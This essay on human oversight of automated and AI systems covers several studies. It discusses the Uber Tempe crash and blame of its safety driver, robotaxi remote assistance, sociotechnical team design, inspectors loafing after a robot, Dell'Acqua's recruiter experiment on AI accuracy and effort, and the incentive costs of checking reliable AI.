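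Marc Green, who writes about human error, makes much the same objection to "complacency" as Moray and Inagaki. He argues that repeatedly driving the same route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and finds it inexplicable that the Board recognised this and still named the operator as the probable cause. "Inevitable" is too strong, since the crash data don't show how other operators behaved on the same loop. But the 18 known offenders show that Uber had good reason to expect lapses.

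In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of an impact. Elish applies the idea to the Tempe crash, after which news coverage quickly shifted from the car to the safety driver, and the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. Elish also questions whether the safety driver's job made sense, given what was known about how badly people take over from automation in an emergency.

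Operators are not always blamed for accidents. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not have known that it had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. On Elish's account, moral crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, highly publicised accident with an operator visibly at the scene.

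Elish's idea only partly fits Vasquez. Her other cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misread the situation partly because the control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level. Vasquez could see the road and brake, so it is fair to hold her responsible for watching a show. But Uber decided how many people sat in the car, which braking systems were on, when the alert sounded and whether anyone checked the camera footage. Robert Sumwalt, the Board's chairman, called the failures of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", as Transport Topics reported in *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*.

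Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further, Fortune (2019) reported. In 2020 prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, ABC15 reported.

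### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation that May. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph. It had also redesigned the operator's job:

- Two "mission specialists" rode in each car. The one in the driver's seat only monitored the road and took over when necessary, while the other logged events and acted as a second monitor.
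- Time in the driver's seat was limited to four hours per shift, with a break after two.
- A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

The engineers resolved the conflict with Volvo's system by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and agreeing which system's braking commands would take priority. They removed the one-second delay, let the software brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact, and made it keep an object's past positions after reclassifying the object. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

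Uber made these changes together, and on a slower, shorter route, so their separate effects are unknown. The camera addresses the failure in Tempe most directly, because it can detect that an operator has looked away from the road while there is still time to act. However, it tracks only where the operator is looking, so it can miss one who is facing the road but not paying attention.

### Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

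By 2026 many companies had removed the safety driver. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that the world had about 8,000 commercial robotaxis at the end of 2025, and that by March 2026 passengers in more than 20 cities could pay for a ride without a safety driver. People still help these cars remotely.

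The clearest published figures come from the US company Waymo, which had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles as of 17 February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, compared with one or two people in each of Uber's test cars. The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. They advise the car but do not steer it, The Star reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

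Waymo's agents also do not watch the cars continuously. They respond when a car requests help, and the car can reject their suggestions, according to a summary of Waymo's letter to Congress in Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*. Nobody has to do Vasquez's job of watching a road for hours in case of a rare mistake. But an agent can catch only the problems that the car detects. Uber's software was confident in one wrong classification after another until 1.2 seconds before impact, so nothing would have triggered a request for help. Remote assistance therefore helps when the software is uncertain, but protection against confident errors has to come from the software itself or from an independent system such as Volvo's brakes.

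Remote workers can also make mistakes. techyes (2026) linked remote agents to several safety incidents. In one of them, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, went past a school bus. Practices differ between companies. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven of them, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. Senator Markey's office (2026) described "a patchwork of safety practices" and a lack of transparency about what remote workers do. He wants federal oversight, with stricter safeguards for cars that have no backup driver.

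Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the real issue is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. Determining this would require data on how often cars fail to ask for help when they need it and how often the help they get is wrong, which counts of agents and vehicles don't provide.

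## Factory teams that deal with failures of AI-assisted machines

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars. A factory usually has several people near each machine already, so its managers instead have to choose who may stop the machine, who tells whom about a fault, and whether the team or a supervisor decides what to do next. Research on these choices began in coal mines, decades before machines used AI.

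### How mechanisation divided the miners

*Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951) describes what happened when pits in County Durham brought in machines. Before then, two or three miners worked a short stretch of coal together and did every job themselves, from cutting and loading to propping up the roof. If the coal came away badly, the men who had cut it and had to load it noticed the problem and decided among themselves what to do.

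The longwall method used a cutting machine and a conveyor along one long face. Managers divided the work among three shifts. One cut the coal, another moved the conveyor forward, and a third loaded the coal. A bad cut might now go unnoticed until the loaders arrived hours later, when the men who had made it were at home. Each shift could blame another, and only the managers were responsible for the whole cycle. Trist and Bamforth argued that mechanisation had destroyed the small groups on which both safety and output depended.

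The machines did not require this arrangement. Trist later helped compare different ways of organising longwall teams, some of which regulated themselves and split a common pay packet equally. He called their way of working "responsible autonomy". Under equal pay, a miner who left a fault for the next shift lost money too. Group working also lasted longer in British mining than the 1951 paper might suggest. According to Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, it survived new payment systems and new machinery, and ended only when full automation let managers monitor how the miners worked.

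In both the mine and AI-assisted inspection, a fault can arise some time before anyone is able to act on it, and the person who can act may not be the one who was there when it arose. The miners were not catching machine errors in the way an inspector checking an AI system does, though, because a coal cutter makes no judgements.

### Cherns's design principles

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, where this research began, turned it into advice for designers in *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* (1976). Three of his ideas bear directly on error catching:

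- **Correct a deviation where it arises.** The people who first meet a problem should deal with it, rather than pass it up the hierarchy.
- **Send information to the people who need it in order to act.** Many organisations send it upwards so that managers can exercise control, and the people beside the machine never see it.
- **Design the social and technical sides together.** An organisation should not choose the machine first and then fit jobs around whatever is left.

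Cherns also advised designers to specify no more than they must and to leave the method to the people doing the work.

Suppose an AI camera on a packaging line rejects badly sealed bags. The supplier changes the plastic film, and the camera starts to pass bags that leak. The packer at the end of the line is the first to feel a wet bag. If the plant was designed according to Cherns's principles, the packer can stop the line, look up what the camera recorded for that bag and ask the machine operator what has changed. Otherwise, the packer puts the bag aside and fills in a form for a supervisor, while the camera keeps passing leaking bags.

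Teams need information as well as the authority to act. Later writers on sociotechnical design distinguished semi-autonomous groups, which are allowed to make decisions but may lack the means to make them well, from self-managing groups, which have both the authority and the knowledge. Uber's operator, for example, could brake but got no warning that the software had detected an emergency.

Cherns offered these principles as advice. Finding out whether they help people deal with faulty automation requires comparing teams that follow them with teams that do not.

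### Self-managed and hierarchical teams compared

*How team organization influences the ability to solve automation failures* (Krzywdzinski, Wotschack and colleagues, 2025) compared hierarchical and self-managed teams in a laboratory set up to resemble a factory. The teams operated automated machinery that did the production work, and had to resolve its failures with help from an AI-based assistant.

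*Ironies of automation revisited*, an earlier experimental study by members of the same group, applies Bainbridge's argument to modern factories, where workers who run autonomous systems get less direct feedback and fewer chances to learn. This worried the researchers, and in the 2025 experiment they tested whether how the team was organised could make up for some of the loss.

The self-managed teams communicated more often and communicated better. They were also more productive and made fewer errors. Krzywdzinski and colleagues then used a structural equation model, a statistical method for estimating several relationships at once, to test why. In its simplest form, such an analysis splits the total effect of team organisation on performance, *c*, into two parts:

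*c* = *ab* + *c′*

Here *a* is the effect of team organisation on communication, and *b* is the effect of communication on performance among teams with the same organisation. Their product, *ab*, is the effect of organisation on performance through communication, and *c′* is the remaining effect. The researchers found full mediation, meaning they detected no remaining effect of organisation after accounting for communication. On this reading, self-managed teams did better because they talked more and better, not because, say, they felt freer or more motivated.

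If that is right, a plant could keep its supervisors, because a hierarchical team that communicated as much and as well as a self-managed one should perform about as well. Krzywdzinski and colleagues accordingly recommend either self-management or better communication within hierarchies. But the experiment supports the link between organisation and communication more firmly than the link between communication and performance, because the researchers chose how each team was organised but did not control how it communicated. Capable teams may both talk well and solve problems quickly, and a team that is making progress has more to talk about. A stronger test would give hierarchical teams a better way to communicate and change nothing else.

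The study measured productivity and quality, not how often teams caught the machine's faults. A team could make fewer errors because it noticed more of those faults, repaired them faster, or made fewer mistakes of its own. The result is therefore better evidence about correcting failures than about noticing them.

### Does AI make teams talk less?

AI may reduce communication within teams, which is a problem if communication matters this much. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI member communicated less often, and for less time, than all-human teams on the same task. As the task became harder, the all-human teams talked slightly more and the teams with an AI talked less. The AI communicated more than its human teammates. Rules that allowed freer communication increased it in both kinds of team, so better team design may solve part of the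 problem.

Something similar may happen when each worker has a private AI assistant. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes short research projects in which people worked with AI under time pressure. One team wrote in its notes that AI is a "multiplier for personal work not team work". Another team struggled to understand a summary it had received, which was drafted by Anthropic's model Claude and full of unexplained acronyms. The paper proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that private sessions reduce communication between colleagues. If this also happens in factories, an operator who asks an assistant about a strange noise may never mention it to the next shift.

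Experience at Ericsson, the telecommunications equipment maker, suggests the opposite. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (2022) studied the company's adoption of software that sends each fault report to the team it predicts is responsible. In most cases communication increased and improved. When the software chose the wrong team, the engineers had to write down why the fault was not theirs, and their explanation stayed with the report for the next team to read. Discussions also started earlier. Some employees wondered whether communication might fall again if the software became very accurate.

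The difference between these cases probably depends more on where people put their corrections than on AI itself. Ericsson's engineers wrote theirs on a record that everyone involved could see, whereas colleagues can't see a question typed into a private chat.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

A team can discuss a fault only if someone notices it. Many manufacturers still inspect products by eye, which *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes as tedious, tiring and prone to error. It cites an industry estimate that poor quality accounts for 10% to 15% of manufacturers' operating expenses. An obvious remedy is to have a machine inspect first and a person second, on the assumption that two checks are better than one.

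*Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people inspect items less carefully when a robot has already inspected them. The study looked for social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task as part of a team than alone. Earlier research on human teams found that loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague performs well and when team members duplicate each other's work. A second inspection after a reliable robot meets all three conditions.

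The researchers analysed results from 42 students, who each searched the same 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others received images with red marks around defects that a robotic arm called Panda had supposedly found, and they had to find anything the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks. The researchers had actually placed the marks, and Panda inspected nothing, although students watched it move a camera over some boards and could hear it working behind a partition.

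The images came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects per block. Panda marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last.

The images were blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a person uncovered and how long they spent on it. By these measures, the students with the robot put in about as much effort as the others. Both groups uncovered around 90% of the image area and spent about 19 seconds on each image at the start and about 11 by the end. Both also said afterwards that they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task.

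Yet students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 (85%) of the five critical defects that the robot missed, while those who followed the robot on the same boards found 3.3 (66%).

### Looking without attending

Cymek and colleagues concluded that the students who followed the robot kept up the physical routine of searching but thought less about what they saw. The researchers compare this with an earlier experiment in which people opened information showing that an automated aid was wrong, but failed to notice the error and afterwards could not say what the information was. Airline pilots have likewise looked at the display that shows what their autopilot is doing without realising it was in the wrong mode.

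An employer that monitored its checkers by time per item, the share of the screen they viewed or their own accounts would have seen nothing unusual in this experiment. The difference appeared only in how many defects the checkers caught, which the researchers could count because they had planted the defects.

Factors other than inattention could also explain the result. The students working alone may have had more practice, because they had been finding defects for about an hour, while those with the robot never had to find one unaided for three blocks. The students with the robot had also learned from 240 images that unmarked areas had no defects, and researchers on visual search have found that people often miss targets they rarely encounter, with or without a partner. The experiment also cannot show that the loss was social, because it had no group that followed a human inspector, and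 automation complacency would produce the same result.

The statistical evidence is also modest. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Results also varied more among the students with the robot, so the average loss of about one defect in five does not describe each of them.

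Even if people's checking did weaken, the robot could still improve the final product, as with Skitka's flight aid. In the last block, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects and people found another 3.3. That makes about 22 in total, provided that nobody removed a correct mark, whereas people working alone found about 19. These totals are only an illustration, because the researchers chose how good the robot was.

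### Hiding the first inspector's marks

Cymek (2024) then tested whether the weakness comes from checking second or from seeing the first answer. The two experiments in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* used pairs of people instead of a robot. Participants searched 320 images for a rare target, the letter E, in a task that imitated reading mammograms.

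In the first experiment neither inspector saw the other's marks, and Cymek found no loafing in either position. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two people who each find 40% independently should find about 64% between them, so the pairs did slightly better than that.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed their partner had made. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct in the first three blocks and absent from the last, as if a good colleague had become tired. This left nine targets for the second inspector to find.

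| | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last block, out of 9 | False alarms in the whole experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors searched for less time than first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. But they did not differ reliably from people working alone in search time or targets found, and the pairs found nearly twice as many targets as one person did. A second check therefore kept most of its value even when the second inspector could see the marks. Cymek reports that in an earlier study, where people checked chemicals while doing two other jobs, second checkers who could see the first result reduced their effort much more. A heavier workload may explain the difference, as it did in the flight simulators, but the studies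 also differed in other ways.

A factory could let the person inspect each board before the machine's marks appear. Nobody in these experiments tried that with a robot, and it takes longer because the inspector has to search every board without the machine's help. A plant could instead hide the marks on a random sample of boards, which would also let it measure its inspectors' catch rate.

Other research suggests that an AI partner does not always make people withdraw. In the experiments in *Idle Minds* (2025), the effect of AI on loafing depended on how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people whose team had committed a moral failure accepted more of the responsibility when their partner was an AI (an average rating of 47.8) than when it was human (40.8). People may instead accept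 less responsibility when managers present an AI tool as an "employee". Feeling responsible also does not ensure that people check well, since the students who followed Panda felt responsible and still missed more defects.

### Where self-management can fail

Research on loafing also points to a problem with Trist's coal teams. People tend to loaf when their individual contributions are hard to identify, as they are in self-managed groups that share tasks, results and equal pay. The miners had a safeguard that a modern plant may lack, because they worked side by side and a badly set prop could kill the man who set it or his mate. In a factory where AI does most of the inspection, colleagues can't see when someone checks a screen carelessly, and the mistake doesn't endanger them. A self-managed team there probably needs to name the person responsible for each check, even if members take turns.

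Some teams will also manage themselves badly. Members who chose one another may become overconfident early and stop questioning a machine that has worked well so far. Others may dislike the uncertainty of having no one in charge. Output often falls while workers regroup their tasks, so a company that expects quick results may abandon the change too soon.

Laboratory teams break up within hours, so they cannot show how a factory team deals with machine failures over several years. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) gives a reason to think that time matters. In its experiment, automated co-workers were randomly assigned to small laboratory "firms" that played a team game on a Nintendo console. The AI was better at the game than people were, but the teams that received it performed worse overall, failed to coordinate more often, trusted each other less and put in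 less individual effort. The effects on performance and coordination were especially large in the short term, and in teams of low or medium skill. An experiment that ends after one session may therefore exaggerate how much AI disrupts a team, and perhaps also how much a team gains from talking. A crew that has run one machine for five years may need few words to agree on a fault, but if it has seen no serious failure in that time, it could also be less watchful than a laboratory team.

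The people in these experiments also knew researchers were observing them, which may have kept their effort up. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek said that the laboratory setting was the main limitation of the circuit-board study and that the next step was to test skilled workers who routinely work in teams with robots.

Another drawback of fixing faults on the spot is that the better the shifts are at it, the less the engineers hear about the faults. Suppose the camera on the packaging line misreads the new film, and each of three shifts resets it twice a day. Each reset takes only a minute, so each shift sees a small nuisance, but the plant has 42 resets a week. The packers cannot remove the cause, because only the engineers can retrain the camera's software.

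Cherns's advice on information suggests a solution. The packer needs information to stop one leaking bag and the engineer needs it to prevent the next thousand, so the plant should send it to both. Ericsson's engineers did something like this when they wrote their objections on the fault report itself. How a company uses such records will affect whether workers keep them honestly. *Two types of bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) distinguishes formal procedures that help employees master their tasks from those that force effort and compliance out of them. If supervisors use the log of resets to see which shift stops the line most often, workers will reset the camera without logging it. If engineers use the log to repair the camera, and tell the shifts when it is fixed, the packers will have a reason to report the next fault, unlike the tutors who checked an AI learning assistant.

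## Recruiters given better and worse AI advice

People may check a more accurate inspection camera less carefully, so a factory that buys the most accurate one will not necessarily get the best final product. In a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this possibility in recruitment by keeping the job the same and varying the quality of the AI.

### Four groups of recruiters

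Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters through an online platform. He paid them their usual rate for an hour's work and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter looked at 44 applications for a software engineering job, clicking to open parts of each CV, and decided whom to interview.

Dell'Acqua told the recruiters to judge only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so every decision had a right answer, which is rare in real hiring.

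He assigned the recruiters at random to four groups. One worked without AI. The other three saw AI recommendations that their instructions described as correct in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases. The 85% system was the best of those that about 400 software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, and the 75% system combined two middling ones. The third, "perfect" system reported the right answers. The design was augmentation-style because recruiters still judged every applicant, though any who copied the recommendations were in effect letting the AI do the job.

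Recruiters first judged 12 practice applications and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then judged 32 more without feedback. The table shows results on those 32 for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figures for the groups with AI are the average without AI plus the paper's estimated effects, which adjust for recruiters' characteristics.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
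|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score that includes confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Decisions that followed the AI | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% system, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker, since the one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). For the gap in the score that includes confidence, the p-value is 0.06 or 0.05, depending on which characteristics the analysis adjusts for, which is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The number of clicks did not differ reliably, so recruiters with the 75% system seem to have spent more time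 on about the same amount of information.

Dell'Acqua reports that experience also made a difference. Recruiters who said they had considerable experience gained 3.1 points from the 75% system, while the others gained 0.4. With the perfect system, experienced recruiters gained less than the others, 10.9 points compared with 16.8. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters thinking more independently, which helps when the advice is poor and hurts when it is always right. But the analysis included only 49 less experienced recruiters, about 12 for each version of the AI, and the margins of error overlap.

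### Why a better AI might lead to worse decisions

Dell’Acqua explains the results with a mathematical model of a recruiter who has to decide whether a candidate deserves a closer look. Each candidate is either good or not, and a share *p* of them are good. The AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. A number *a* describes its precision: when *a* = 1 the scores are random, and as *a* rises, good candidates score closer to 1 and the rest closer to 0. After seeing the score, the recruiter should believe that the candidate is good with probability

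*P* = *ps*ᵃ⁻¹ / [*ps*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹]

The recruiter can go along with the AI and be right with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. Or the recruiter can investigate, which always reveals the truth but takes effort worth *C*. A right decision is worth 1, so investigating yields 1 − *C*. Investigating is worthwhile only if *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, meaning the score leaves enough doubt.

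A more precise AI leaves less doubt, so the recruiter investigates fewer candidates and misses a larger share of the errors the AI still makes. The table shows this for a pool in which half the candidates are good and investigating costs 0.2.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter investigates | Joint accuracy | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 96% |
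| 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 84% |
| 85% | 32% | 95.9% | 73% |
| 97% | 6% | 98.8% | 61% |

Joint accuracy falls as the AI improves from useless to fairly good, then recovers as the AI approaches perfection. The catch rate falls throughout. With these numbers, a manager who replaced the 85% system with the 97% one would see decisions improve even though the recruiter had almost stopped checking the AI's advice.

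The model assumes that investigation never fails, so the recruiter and the AI together can never do worse than the AI alone. It also implies that distrusting the AI can only improve decisions. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this excludes overconfident people who override an AI that is better than they are. In a later model, from *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), workers can misjudge the AI's ability, and their effort depends on what they believe about it.

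### Would the AI have done better alone?

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) reports that real recruiters given AI advice that was 85% accurate made correct decisions only about 74% of the time. An employer would have gained about 11 percentage points of accuracy on this task by using the AI alone. Recruiters with the 75% accurate system roughly matched it, so they did not improve on it either. Collins concludes that people should not be doing simple prediction tasks like this one.

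"Falling asleep" describes only part of what went wrong. The 85% accurate system made about 15 errors per 100 applications, but the recruiters using it made about 26. At most 15 of those could have come from missing the AI's errors, so at least about 11 came from rejecting correct advice.

The paper does not report catch rates, but its figures for accuracy and agreement imply them. Recruiters with the 85%-accurate system would have caught about 8 of the 15 errors (about 52%) and wrongly rejected about 18 correct recommendations. Those with the 75%-accurate system would have caught about 24 of 25 errors (about 95%) and wrongly rejected about 23 correct recommendations.

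The 95% is hard to believe, because unaided recruiters got 28% of their decisions wrong. Two judges who are each right 75% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, should agree on about 63% of applications. These recruiters agreed with the AI on only 53%, less than expected if they had ignored it. The agreement figure may measure something narrower than whether the two decisions matched. The direction of the difference supports Dell'Acqua's argument that people catch fewer of a better AI's errors, but its size is too uncertain to rely on.

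Collins also objects that the groups read different descriptions. One group read that its system had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that its system had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". These words may have affected recruiters more than the percentages did. Recruiters had little other evidence of accuracy, since they saw only eight recommendations with feedback. The better system would typically get about one of the eight wrong, and the worse system about two. Collins suspects that a repeat of the experiment would not find the difference in accuracy, though he is more optimistic that it would find the difference in time.

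If the wording caused the effect, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly. Either way, the gap might be due to chance, so it is a poor reason to buy a worse AI.

### When people add something the AI lacks

The experiment gave recruiters little chance to use their own knowledge. They saw a few facts from the same survey the engineers used to build the algorithms, and they could not call candidates or judge them on anything except mathematics. On the job, a recruiter may know that the team needs someone who can explain code to customers, or may recognise a CV written to get past screening software. Dell'Acqua writes that human effort matters most when workers have information that the machine lacks or cannot use well.

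A much larger body of evidence supports this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

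The average hides two opposite patterns. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
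| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, so someone who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one will also struggle to judge the AI's recommendations. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were like the people judging hotel reviews in that they were less accurate than the AI, at 72% against 85%.

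The pattern has persisted in research on newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same group, found that people with AI still did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53 across 1,955 results). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). There are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. They also improved on questions the AI could not solve, which they could not have done by copying its answers.

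The average may be so poor partly because experiments rarely let people learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only ten had told participants in any condition whether their decisions were right. Results tended to be better with this feedback, especially when the AI also explained its advice. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results than the human or the AI, whichever was better, achieved alone. But no experiment had compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Dell'Acqua's recruiters stopped receiving feedback before the scored part began.

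People also contribute more when their errors differ from the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Combining human and AI diagnoses was more accurate than using either alone, because people and AI made systematically different errors. An office can do something similar by collecting the person's judgement before showing the AI's.

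People find it hard to combine an AI's assessment with their own. In a study of radiologists described in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the AI outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those with its help did no better on average than those without it. They gave its assessment too little weight. They also forgot that the AI was often looking at the same evidence they were, so they counted it twice. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, said that a slightly weaker AI might make a better partner if it used information the person had not already seen. This is a more convincing argument for a weaker AI than keeping people attentive, because the AI would give them new information.

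### Leaving people the uncertain cases

An employer could also let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and give people the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with online fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements with the help of an AI that gave the probability that each was true. Unlike the AI, participants could search the web, so they had access to information it lacked.

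When the AI rated a statement 50% likely to be true, a guess based on that rating would have been right half the time, but participants were right 62% of the time. When the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true or certainly false than when it gave a rating of 50%. This is the loss of effort that Dell'Acqua described, but it was too small to justify vaguer advice. Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI should always give people its exact probability.

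In the best design, the AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people judged the rest after seeing the AI's probability. The researchers predicted 75.1% accuracy for this design, compared with 73.5% when people judged every statement with the AI's help. Accuracy in a second experiment was within 1.6 percentage points of all their predictions. They predicted 74.8% accuracy if people judged the uncertain statements without AI advice, so showing them the AI's probability would add only 0.3 points.

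This design suits an employer that cares only about the number of correct decisions. But it also guarantees that nobody catches the AI's confident errors. Even an AI with accurate confidence ratings will be wrong on one in 20 of the statements it rates 95% likely. That may be acceptable for routine statements, but it would be a serious weakness in a system like Uber's, whose software was confident and wrong.

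### The rising price of a careful check

Even people who could improve on an AI's decisions need a reason to check them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains an argument by the school's Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that providing this reason gets more expensive as AI improves. An employer usually can't see how carefully someone has checked an output, so it has to reward results. But a person who approves everything from a reliable AI will also get good results.

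Suppose the time and effort of a check are worth 4 to a worker, and a check finds 80% of errors. If the AI errs on a share *p* of its outputs, each check has a 0.8*p* chance of catching an error. A reward *R* per caught error makes checking worthwhile only if 0.8*pR* is greater than 4, so *R* must exceed 5/*p*.

| AI error rate | Average number of checks per caught error | Reward per caught error must exceed |
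|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | 50 |
| 2% | 62.5 | 250 |
| 0.2% | 625 | 2,500 |

The reward grows, but the employer pays it less often, so the average cost stays at 4 per check. The reward becomes expensive when the employer cannot tell a caught error from an output that was right from the start, and so pays for every correct final result. Checking still raises the chance of a correct result by only 0.8*p*, so the reward has to be just as large, but the employer now pays it for almost every output. At an error rate of 0.2%, that is about 2,500 per output for a check that costs the worker 4.

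If a missed error costs the company 100,000, a check at that error rate saves 160 on average, so it is well worth paying 4 for the check, but not 2,500. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A rational company might respond by delaying the better AI, choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or dropping the checks and accepting occasional failures. Dropping the checks is sometimes right anyway. If a missed error costs only 1,000, the same check saves 1.60 on average, which is less than 4.

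More elaborate payment schemes do not solve the problem if they depend only on accuracy. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the required pay grows without limit as errors become rarer, even if the employer uses random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy or comparisons between workers. Paying only for confirmed catches avoids this, but the employer would then have to check whether each rejected output was wrong, and a worker might review hundreds of outputs without earning anything.

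This argument assumes that workers respond only to pay and their own effort. Professional pride and accountability also motivate people, and nobody has shown that checkers in practice stop at the point the formula predicts. Wharton's advice includes choosing AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses across tasks, so that people know where to look for errors. Each check would then be more likely to find one, which helps regardless of what motivates the checker.

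### Searching for something that is rarely there

Better incentives will not help much if people look carefully and still miss rare errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

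Wolfe and colleagues later found that people who rarely see a target become more willing to answer "nothing there". They miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms, much like the invoice clerk whose catch rate and false overrides both fell between January and June. Like volunteers, newly trained American airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare. Some of the misses may be hasty responses. In a simpler search task, Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that letting people correct their previous answer removed most of the effect. An "undo" button is therefore worth having, although it did not solve the problem in Wolfe's harder searches.

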